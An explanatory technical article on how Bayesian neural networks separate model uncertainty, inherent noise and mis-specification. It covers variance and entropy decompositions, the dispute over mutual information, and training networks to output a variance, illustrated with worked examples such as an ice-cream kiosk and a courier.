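# Model uncertainty, inherent noise and model mis-specification in the predictions of Bayesian neural networks

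## What a Bayesian neural network predicts, and why its uncertainty has several causes

A Bayesian neural network predicts a spread of possible answers, each with a probability, whereas an ordinary neural network gives a single answer. The middle of the spread serves as the forecast, and the width shows how far off the forecast may be. The spread can be wide for several reasons: the training data may leave the network's internal settings in doubt, the outcome may vary by chance, or the network may rest on a false assumption.

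### From weights to a predictive distribution

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and outputs a number, such as tomorrow's sales. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum before passing it on. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs close to the answers in the training data, and ordinary training ends with a single set of weights.

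Training a neural network produces one set of weights, but other sets would have done nearly as well. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starts, produces different weights. The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidate sets and attaches a probability to each.

Those probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which Valdenegro-Toro illustrates with a medical test. One person in a thousand has an infection, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. Of 100,000 people, 100 are infected, and 80 of them test positive. About 19,980 of the other 99,900 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the chance of infection from 0.1 per cent to 80 in 20,060, or about 0.4 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is the prior, the 80 per cent is the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if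 the hypothesis is true), and the 0.4 per cent is the posterior.

For a network, the hypotheses are settings of the weights, $w$, and the evidence is the training data, $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The right side contains the likelihood and the prior, and dividing by $p(D)$ makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

As a simple example, a network with a single weight, $w$, predicts how many cones an ice-cream kiosk will sell in a day. Expected sales equal $w$ times the temperature in degrees Celsius. The weight can only be 4, 5 or 6, and the owner has no reason to favour any of them. Actual sales scatter around the expected figure in a bell curve, typically by about 10 cones. The kiosk then sells 104 cones on a 20 °C day.

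| Weight | Prior | Expected sales at 20 °C | Posterior after selling 104 | Expected sales at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 80 | 4.5% | 120 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 100 | 73.4% | 150 |
| 6 | 33.3% | 120 | 22.1% | 180 |

Each of the three weights gives its own bell curve of sales for a day at 30 °C. The owner's forecast, called the predictive distribution, is the average of these curves, with each curve counted in proportion to the posterior probability of its weight. It centres on 155 cones, a little above the 150 that the most probable weight alone would give.

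A useful network has thousands or millions of weights, each of which can take any value, so the sum over three rows becomes an integral:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

with $x$ the new input and $y$ a possible outcome. Nobody can work this out exactly for a large network, because $p(D)$ is itself a total over every possible setting of the weights. Practitioners draw a manageable number of settings from an approximation to the posterior and average their predictions instead. How good the approximation is, and what it costs, has occupied the field for years. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that drawing samples from the posterior now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it, where older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. They are advocates of sampling, and they concede that most uses so far involve networks with only millions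 of weights.

### Measuring the spread

The scatter of 10 cones in the kiosk example is a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If sales of 90 and 110 are equally likely, the average is 100, the variance is also 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The kiosk's forecast for 30 °C has a standard deviation of nearly 18, because it includes doubt about the weight as well as the daily scatter.

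A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In a bell curve, 95 per cent of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which for the kiosk gives a range of roughly 120 to 190 cones. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, built intervals this way to monitor the company's data. An alert went out whenever a figure fell outside its 95 per cent interval, so intervals that were too narrow would produce false alarms.

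Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. It is the simplest check on whether 95 per cent intervals contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time, but it can mislead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish average coverage over all inputs from coverage at each particular input. If one day in twenty falls in a heatwave, the kiosk's intervals could contain the outcome on every ordinary day, miss it on every heatwave day, and still have exactly 95 per cent coverage on average.

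Variance suits quantities. Where the outcome is a category, such as rain or no rain, the usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of category $c$. A forecast of 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two categories allow. A forecast of 90–10 has 0.47 bits, and complete certainty has none. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, use entropy to sum up the probabilities that a network assigns to labels for an image. They warn that the scores of an ordinary classification network do not necessarily capture doubt about the weights. Such scores come from one setting of the weights, so low entropy may mean only that this one setting gives a lopsided answer.

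### What the model class leaves out

For each fixed weight, the kiosk model gives a bell curve of sales at every temperature. The model class is the set of these predictions for all permitted weights, and it includes the assumed form of the noise. Bayes' rule distributes probability among the members of this class and gives none to anything outside it, whatever the data look like.

A narrow class, such as straight-line models, is bound to do badly on data that do not follow a straight line, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Neural networks are far more flexible. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. However, Arbel and colleagues point out that the number of units needed may grow exponentially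 with the number of inputs.

A second problem is that the theorem covers only the curve of expected outcomes, so the modeller must choose how to describe the scatter around it. A common choice, which Zhu and Laptev make, is a bell curve of the same width at every input. If sales vary more on hot days than on cool ones, no setting of the weights in such a model gives the right distribution, however well it fits the expected sales. Kendall and Gal let the width vary with the input, which enlarges the class of distributions the model can represent. According to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of AI methods in physics, a Bayesian network covers the natural variability of the data "when included in the likelihood".

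### Three causes in one forecast

Suppose the kiosk owner needs a forecast for a Saturday at 36 °C. The records contain only two days that hot, so quite different weights fit them about equally well but give different forecasts, and this disagreement is model uncertainty. Sales would also vary between equally hot Saturdays, for example because a coach party comes on one and not the next. This variation is inherent noise, and it would remain even with a century of records. Sales may also fall above 34 °C because people stay indoors. If so, a model that multiplies the temperature by a fixed positive weight is mis-specified, because it cannot represent the fall. A thousand more records from mild days would settle the weight and narrow the interval, but the heatwave forecast would still be wrong. (Some authors also use "mis-specification" for a change of circumstances that makes the old records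 unrepresentative, such as a rival opening across the road.)

### Why anyone wants them apart

Each cause of uncertainty has its own remedy. If the weights are uncertain, the owner should collect more data, preferably from hot days. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments on choosing which examples to label next when labels are expensive. Choosing the examples with the highest model uncertainty improved the classifier more than choosing at random or by entropy, which does not separate the causes. Adding examples with high inherent noise did not help.

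More records of the same kind don't reduce noise. The owner can carry spare stock or measure something new, such as coach bookings. If the model is wrong, the owner needs a different one, and should make no forecast until there is one. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) suggests passing uncertain cases to human experts, which makes sense if the expert knows something the model doesn't, but not if the outcome is as random as a coin toss.

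The coin example is also the standard argument against distinguishing chance from ignorance. A US panel on earthquake hazards observed in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) that a rational person should bet the same way before a coin is tossed and after it has landed unseen. The uncertainty is entirely chance before the toss and entirely ignorance afterwards, but the odds are even both times. Only the total uncertainty matters for a single decision that cannot be postponed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this, but reply that people can often postpone a decision, refuse to make it, or gather more information.

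The panel gave an example where the source of uncertainty matters. If the estimated hazard at a site may change during a building's lifetime, the original design should allow for that, because a later increase can force an expensive refit, while a later decrease saves little. Only uncertainty that new knowledge could resolve can change the estimate in this way.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give another reason, which may be the most important for anyone who makes many forecasts: ignorance can make otherwise independent events dependent. At the kiosk, a daily scatter of 10 cones adds up to only about 100 cones over a hundred days at 30 °C, because good days offset bad ones. If the weight is too high by 1, sales fall short of the forecast by 30 cones every day and by 3,000 over the season. An owner who treated both errors as noise would badly underestimate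 the risk of a poor summer.

### Where the words came from

Most of the literature uses the older terms "aleatoric" (or "aleatory") for uncertainty due to chance and "epistemic" for uncertainty due to ignorance. The words come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Gruber and colleagues trace the pair to the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1975 history of probability, where the terms distinguish probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief.

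Risk analysts used this distinction to classify the uncertainties in their calculations. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how the safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste, treated disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as matters of chance, and poorly known inputs to the calculation as matters of ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen later proposed a practical criterion, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

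On that definition, whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on the model as well as on the world. The earthquake panel's example is a region where analysts can treat tremors as random events or as caused by faults whose number and position they do not know. The total uncertainty is about the same either way, but the epistemic share is far larger in the model with faults. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) complain in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that many authors in engineering still mix the two.

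Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues, who applied it to medical decisions in 2014, and Kendall and Gal argued for it in deep learning in 2017. According to Gruber and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty had once included doubt about which kind of model was right. They say that because neural networks were so flexible, researchers came to assume that the model class contained the truth, and treated epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the weights alone.

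In 2017, Zhu and Laptev divided predictive uncertainty into model uncertainty, inherent noise and model misspecification, and called the last "long-overlooked". That was a fair description in machine learning, but structural engineers have a very similar list. JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling*, part of a code for calculating the safety of structures, requires them to account for physical variability, the effect of small samples, and the uncertainties of the model.

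Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Kendall and Gal, like Zhu and Laptev, use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for doubt about the choice of model class, and Valdenegro-Toro counts mis-specification as one form of epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to researchers being interested in more distinct quantities than two words can express. Zhu and Laptev's formula for the variance of a prediction has one term for model uncertainty and one for inherent noise, but none for mis-specification. It assumes that the new outcome arises in the same way as the training data.

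## How predictive uncertainty is split into two terms

Zhu and Laptev's two terms come from the law of total variance, a standard result that splits variance into variation within groups and variation between them. In a Bayesian neural network, each setting of the weights counts as a group, with its own expected outcome and noise. A similar result splits the entropy when the outcome is a category.

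### Splitting the variance

At a given input, let the weights $w$ imply an expected outcome $\mu(w)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(w)$. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. For fixed weights, the average of $y^2$ is therefore $\sigma^2(w) + \mu(w)^2$. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(w)] + \mathbb{E}[\mu(w)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[\mu(w)]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(w)\big) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(w)]$$

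where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the posterior. $\mathrm{Var}(\mu(w))$ is the model uncertainty, meaning the extent to which plausible weights disagree about the expected outcome. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(w)]$ is the inherent noise, averaged over the same weights.

Suppose four networks sampled from the posterior predict means of 9, 10, 11 and 10, with noise variances of 4, 4, 5 and 3. The average of the means is 10, and their squared distances from it are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the model uncertainty is 0.5. The noise variances average 4, so the total variance is 4.5. The sum is exact only if both averages divide by four. Statistical software often divides by three when estimating a variance from four values, which would give 0.67 instead of 0.5. For the ice-cream kiosk at 30 °C, the total variance is about 312, of which 212 comes from uncertainty about the weight and 100 from daily scatter.

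The terms add up as variances but not as standard deviations. Here the standard deviation is 0.71 for model uncertainty, 2 for noise and 2.12 for the whole forecast. A modest amount of model uncertainty therefore hardly widens a prediction interval when the noise is large.

Some networks output a noise variance directly. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) instead used networks that take a random number as an extra input, so the same weights give a different output on each run. They drew 200 settings of the weights and ran the network 200 times with each. They estimated the model uncertainty as the variance of the 200 average outputs, and the noise as the average of the 200 output variances.

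One dataset came from a ship's propulsion plant, and two of its inputs, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, had the same value in every record. Changing either input had little effect on the prediction but a large effect on the model uncertainty. The large effect on uncertainty is correct because the records contain no evidence about what happens at other values.

### Splitting the entropy

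Suppose that $M$ sampled networks classify an image, and that network $m$ gives category $c$ the probability $p_{m,c}$. Averaging over the networks gives the forecast $\bar p_c$, whose entropy measures the total uncertainty. The noise term is the average of the networks' own entropies, which is the uncertainty one would expect to be left with after learning which network was right. Because $\bar p$ is itself an average over the networks, the total can be written as

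$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log_2 \bar p_c$$

and subtracting the average entropy leaves

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log_2 \frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one network's forecast and the average forecast. It is zero if the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. Its average over the networks is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is the usual measure of model uncertainty in classification.

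Mutual information is symmetric. It is the average number of bits that the weights would reveal about the outcome, and also that the outcome would reveal about the weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that Houlsby and colleagues proposed this split in 2011 for choosing which examples to label in order to learn about the weights. Researchers later used it to measure doubt about predictions.

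Two pairs of networks can have the same averaged forecast and the same total uncertainty, but different amounts of noise and model uncertainty. Suppose both networks in the first pair give a 0.5 probability of rain. The average is 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, all of it noise because the networks agree. In the second pair, one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average and total are the same as before, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so noise accounts for 0.08 bits and model uncertainty for the remaining 0.92.

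Entropy can also measure uncertainty about continuous quantities, with an integral in place of the sum, as in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023). This differential entropy is hard to interpret because it depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a differential entropy of −1.27 bits, or 2.05 bits if the unit is ten times smaller. The mutual information does not depend on the unit and is never negative.

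### One identity behind both

Both splits are cases of one result about scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. One proper rule is the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the forecast. Another is the logarithmic rule, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome.

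Let $P_w$ be the forecast from weights $w$, and $\bar P$ the predictive distribution. Let $H_s(P)$ be the expected loss of forecasting $P$ when outcomes really follow $P$, and let $d_s(\bar P, P_w)$ be the extra loss from forecasting $\bar P$ when outcomes follow $P_w$. If outcomes follow $P_w$, the expected loss of $\bar P$ is $H_s(P_w) + d_s(\bar P, P_w)$ by definition. Now average over the posterior. Drawing weights and then an outcome from those weights is the same as drawing an outcome from $\bar P$, so the average loss of $\bar P$ is $H_s(\bar P)$:

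$$H_s(\bar P) = \mathbb{E}_w[H_s(P_w)] + \mathbb{E}_w[d_s(\bar P, P_w)]$$

Chen and Yu (2026) give this proof in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* and derive both familiar splits from it. With squared error, $H_s$ is the variance and $d_s$ is the squared distance between two means. With the logarithmic rule, $H_s$ is the entropy and $d_s$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Other proper rules give other splits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures for numerical outcomes from the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and, like a standard deviation, has the same units as the outcome.

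The identity can also be interpreted in terms of expected loss. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes total uncertainty as the expected loss of the best forecast when the right weights are unknown. The noise term is the expected loss that would remain if the weights were known, and model uncertainty is the difference between the two.

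The amount of model uncertainty depends on the scoring rule. In an example from Chen and Yu, the posterior is divided between two normal distributions, both with mean 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. If the two are equally probable, the variance split shows no model uncertainty, because the means agree, and the whole variance of 2.5 counts as noise. The entropy split gives a total of about 2.68 bits, of which about 0.13 are model uncertainty. Neither answer is wrong. Knowing which distribution was right would not change the central forecast, but it would determine whether the 95 per cent interval is about ±2 or about ±4. Someone who needs reliable intervals should therefore be wary of a variance split that shows no model uncertainty.

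### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but doubt that its two terms properly measure model uncertainty and inherent noise. They list properties they think any measure of uncertainty should have and check whether the terms satisfy them. The terms do satisfy the two least contentious properties: no term should be negative, and model uncertainty should be zero when all the probability is on a single forecast.

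Their examples have yes-or-no outcomes, so each network gives a single probability of "yes" and the posterior becomes a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The table applies the formulas to five of these examples.

| Probabilities of "yes" across the posterior | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
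| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Half at 0.45, half at 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.063 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Wimmer and colleagues expect model uncertainty to be highest when the networks' predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because that is the conventional way to represent knowing nothing. But mutual information is only 0.28 bits there. It is highest when half the networks give 0 and half give 1, even though someone in that position knows that the outcome is certain one way or the other. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

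Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept that description but do not see a defect. Mutual information depends on how far the networks' forecasts lie from their average, and forecasts of 0 and 1 lie as far from it as possible. For prediction, it seems right that mutual information is higher when the networks are split between 0 and 1 than when their forecasts are evenly spread, because learning the right weights would remove all the uncertainty in the first case and, on average, just over a quarter of it in the second. Variance ranks the two cases the same way. Sale and colleagues, a group that includes Wimmer, concede that the requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

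Spreading the networks' probabilities more widely, without moving their average, should not lower the model uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can break this rule. In a footnote to *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), including Wimmer, wrote that this claim "seems to be incorrect". Because the entropy curve is an arch, spreading the probabilities lowers the networks' average entropy. The total uncertainty depends only on the average probability, so it does not change, and mutual information, which is the total minus the average entropy, must grow.

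The original counterexample moves from the third row of the table to the first. This changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so the rule does not cover it, and mutual information rises anyway. Although the claim has been corrected, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, repeat it among their reasons for preferring variance, and Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, repeat it when they compare their own measure with mutual information.

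The total can still be criticized more narrowly for not depending on the spread. It is 1 bit in three rows of the table that represent very different states of knowledge. But the same criticism applies to every total that the scoring-rule identity produces, including the variance, because each depends only on the averaged forecast.

**Change of location.** Moving all the probabilities up or down by the same amount leaves their spread unchanged, and Wimmer and colleagues think that model uncertainty should not change either. The last two rows of the table show that mutual information does change, but by less than they reported. They give 0.04 and 0.08 bits for the two cases, whereas Alamri and colleagues give 0.027 and 0.030 nats (about 0.039 and 0.043 bits), which agrees with the table.

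Variance passes this test, and Alamri and colleagues prove that, among measures derived from the scoring-rule identity, only those based on squared error can pass it in general. Requiring such a measure to pass therefore means choosing squared error as the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 matters far more than the difference between 0.50 and 0.54, which is appropriate if the event is a rare disease.

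Toure and Stephens argue for breaking the rule. If a category has an average probability of 0.01, the variance of its probability cannot exceed 0.0099, however much the networks' predictions differ. They divide each category's variance by twice its average probability. The resulting scores add up approximately to the mutual information and do not vanish for rare categories. In a test on photographs of diabetic eye disease, they used the scores for severe disease to decide which images to refer to a doctor. Among the images that were not referred, this reduced a measure of missed severe cases by 34.7 per cent compared with using mutual information, and by 56.2 per cent compared with using variance.

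The last objection applies to any split that adds two terms to get the total uncertainty. Before a network has seen any data, the total uncertainty and the model uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the noise term must be zero, even where the outcome really is noisy. Mutual information avoids this contradiction only because it is not at its maximum before the network has seen data. When mutual information is used, the noise term is an average over weights that may be badly wrong, and Wimmer and colleagues stress that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

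Sale and colleagues answer part of this objection by interpreting the terms as losses. This gives a good reason to add them, since avoidable and unavoidable losses must sum to the total loss. But it does not make the noise term an accurate estimate of the noise in the world, and the objection is strongest where data are scarce.

### Alternatives

The simplest alternative is to use variance for categories too. Sale and colleagues treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, split the variance of each answer, and add up the results. Their measure of model uncertainty passes the tests on spread and location but fails the one on complete ignorance. In their 2024 tests, the variance and entropy measures detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

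Other researchers keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence but compare the networks in pairs, instead of comparing each with the average. Alamri and colleagues point out that this pairwise measure is infinite if one network gives a category zero probability and another does not, whereas mutual information stays finite.

For numerical outcomes, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) bases its uncertainty measures on the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. These measures satisfy a version of Wimmer and colleagues' list of requirements. Under them, extra spread never reduces model uncertainty, but it may not increase it either.

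A more radical option is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. A uniform distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1 describes a forecaster who knows nothing in the same way as one who knows that all the probabilities are equally common. A set assigns no weights, so it does not imply that they are equally common. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) reviews uncertainty measures for such sets against a separate list of six requirements. The generalised Hartley measure satisfies all six, while the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set fails one. Using these measures requires giving up the ordinary Bayesian posterior, or at least adding something to it.

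Alamri and colleagues recommend choosing a scoring rule according to how errors will count, then using the uncertainty measure that follows from it. This is sensible advice for anyone with a definite use in mind, but it is less helpful for finding a general-purpose measure of ignorance, which Wimmer and colleagues wanted.

### No term for the truth

Whichever of these choices is made, the identity is limited in a more basic way because it does not include the actual distribution of outcomes. The posterior, the forecasts from each setting of the weights, and their average all come from the model, and even the expected losses are averages over outcomes that the model generates.

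Return to the four networks with means of 9, 10, 11 and 10, and suppose that the true mean outcome is 14 and the true noise variance is 4. The expected squared error of the forecast of 10 is then

$$4 + (14 - 10)^2 = 20$$

but the split still gives $0.5 + 4 = 4.5$. The missing 16 is the square of the bias of the mean prediction, which is the gap between the averaged prediction and the true mean. Sampling a thousand networks instead of four would give better estimates of the two terms without revealing the bias, because all the networks come from the same posterior.

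Alamri and colleagues add a third term, which they call grounding, to measure how far the averaged forecast is from the truth. It is exactly this squared bias under squared error, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the averaged forecast from the true distribution under the logarithmic rule. Calculating either one requires the true distribution, which is available in a simulation but not in ordinary use.

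The two terms are enough under certain conditions. Chen and Yu prove that if the model class contains the truth and the posterior concentrates on it, model uncertainty falls to zero and the noise term approaches the true noise as data accumulate. Wimmer and colleagues mention in a footnote that the truth may lie outside the class, but set this possibility aside as "difficult to tackle formally". In that case, the posterior can still concentrate on networks that make the same wrong prediction, and model uncertainty can still fall to zero.

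## Inherent noise: what more data cannot remove

The noise term in each split is a model's estimate of how much outcomes vary when the inputs are the same. At the kiosk, sales differ from one 30 °C day to the next, and the inherent noise at 30 °C is the spread of the distribution those sales come from. If the outcome $Y$ is a quantity, the inherent noise at input $x$ is the variance of its true distribution, $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X = x)$. If the outcome is a category, the noise is the entropy of that distribution. Neither definition involves the model's weights, so the inherent noise does not depend on the model.

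More data improve the estimate of the noise but do not reduce it. If daily sales at a given temperature scatter by 10 cones, an estimate of that scatter from nine days will typically be off by about 2.5 cones, and one from 201 days by about 0.5. With 201 days of data the owner knows the scatter well, but tomorrow's sales are still uncertain by 10 cones.

An estimate of noise should therefore level off above zero as data accumulate. Kendall and Gal checked this with a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. They trained it on a quarter, half and all of a 400-image dataset, and its average estimate of the noise variance was 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49. Model uncertainty fell from 7.7 to 2.8 over the same range. In a second task, labelling street scenes, the noise estimate was 0.106, 0.156 and 0.111, which is less steady but shows no downward trend. These results don't show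 whether the estimates were right, because the true noise in photographs is unknown.

### Rain and the delivery time

An additional input can reduce inherent noise, although more data alone cannot, so the common term "irreducible" can mislead. Suppose a courier's deliveries take 30 minutes on average in dry weather and 36 in rain, it rains half the time, and other causes add a variance of 1. Without the weather, the best forecast is 33 minutes. In either weather, the average time is 3 minutes from that forecast, so the weather contributes a variance of $3^2 = 9$ and the total is 10. A million more records of the same kind would leave the total at 10, but adding the weather as an input would reduce it to 1.

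The general formula is the law of total variance again, with an extra input $Z$ in place of the weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, Z) \mid X\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] \mid X\big)$$

The first term on the right is the noise that remains, on average, once $Z$ is an input. The second is the noise that $Z$ removes. Chen and Yu average over $X$ to get the expected drop:

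$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] \mid X)\big]$$

For the courier, this is 9. They prove a matching result for every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the drop is the mutual information between the outcome and the new input, which is just under 1 bit for the courier.

A variance cannot be negative, so an extra input never raises the true noise on average, though it can on a particular occasion. Suppose the other causes had a variance of 1 in dry weather and 25 in rain. If we didn't know the weather, the total variance would be 9 + 13 = 22, and learning that it was raining would raise it to 25.

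The new input has to be available when the prediction is made. A courier who quotes times the evening before has only a weather forecast. If that forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, the variance is $36 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 1 = 4.24$, compared with 10 without any weather information and 1 when the courier can see whether it is raining.

The amount of noise therefore depends on the inputs supplied as well as on the deliveries themselves. It is irreducible only while those inputs stay fixed. If delivery times depended entirely on measurable causes, including all of those causes as inputs would reduce the noise to zero.

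Chen and Yu tested the effect of adding an input on simulated data, where the true noise is known. Their outcome was $X \sin X + XZ + \varepsilon$, with $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ both random and each with a standard deviation of 0.3. With $X$ alone as input, the true noise variance averages 3.09. With $Z$ as well, it is 0.09. Five networks trained from different random starts on the same 500 cases gave average estimates of 3.32 without $Z$ and 0.089 with it. Two other methods also gave lower estimates when $Z$ was added, but these were still too high, at 0.24 and 0.53. Adding wind speed to the inputs likewise lowered the estimated noise in forecasts for a real turbine.

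To decide which input to add, Depeweg and colleagues suggest looking at which existing inputs most affect the estimated noise, since a strong effect may mean that the input interacts with something unmeasured. In data from a power plant, air temperature and pressure had the most effect on the estimated noise in energy output. They attribute this to the influence of both on a complex combustion process that the other inputs barely describe. This is plausible, but they did not add measurements of the combustion to see whether the noise fell.

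### From a constant to a variance output

The simplest way to estimate noise is to assume that it is the same for every input and average the squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between an actual outcome and the prediction. The residuals should come from data held out of training, as in Uber's forecasting system, because a flexible network can fit some of the noise in its training data.

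Suppose, though, that the standard deviation of kiosk sales is 5 cones on cool days and 15 on hot days, with equally many of each. A model that assumes constant noise estimates it at 11.2 cones, so its 95 per cent interval is about ±22 cones. That interval contains sales on practically all cool days but on only about 86 per cent of hot days.

The usual remedy is a second output. The network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, and training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted bell curve gives to the actual outcome. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one case is

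$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The network can learn the noise variance without being given the true noise as a training label. If the residual is 3, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5, a variance of 9 gives 1.6 and a variance of 81 gives 2.25. The squared-residual term penalises a variance that is too small and the log-variance term penalises one that is too large, so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared residual. Over many cases with similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared residual, which equals the noise variance if the predicted mean is right.

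Nix and Weigend proposed the method in 1994, and Kendall and Gal popularised it in deep learning in 2017. Kendall and Gal's network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which can take any value and avoids division by zero. In their experiments on estimating distance, they replaced the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which penalises absolute errors instead of squared ones, because it usually worked better on images. The estimated noise was highest for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another.

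Kendall and Gal also saw an advantage in dividing by $\sigma^2$. A case with a high predicted variance has less influence on the mean, so a few wrong labels do less damage. On one set of outdoor photographs, the variance output reduced the relative error in distance from 0.167 to 0.149 but hardly changed the root mean squared error.

Xiao and Wang (2018), in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks*, predicted the star ratings of written reviews. Adding only a variance output increased the mean squared error on all four datasets, in the worst case from 0.71 to 0.84.

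### Why likelihood training neglects hard regions

The gradients of the loss suggest a reason. Training changes each output in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The first slope, which is the pull on the predicted mean, equals the error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose the network already fits one case well, with an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and fits another badly, with an error of 1 and a variance of 1. Both variances match the squared errors, but the pull is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is stronger where the error is already smaller. With ordinary squared error, the pulls would be 0.1 and 1.

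In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. The network fit the curve within 100,000 updates when trained on squared error, but when trained on the likelihood it still had not fit all of the curve after ten million.

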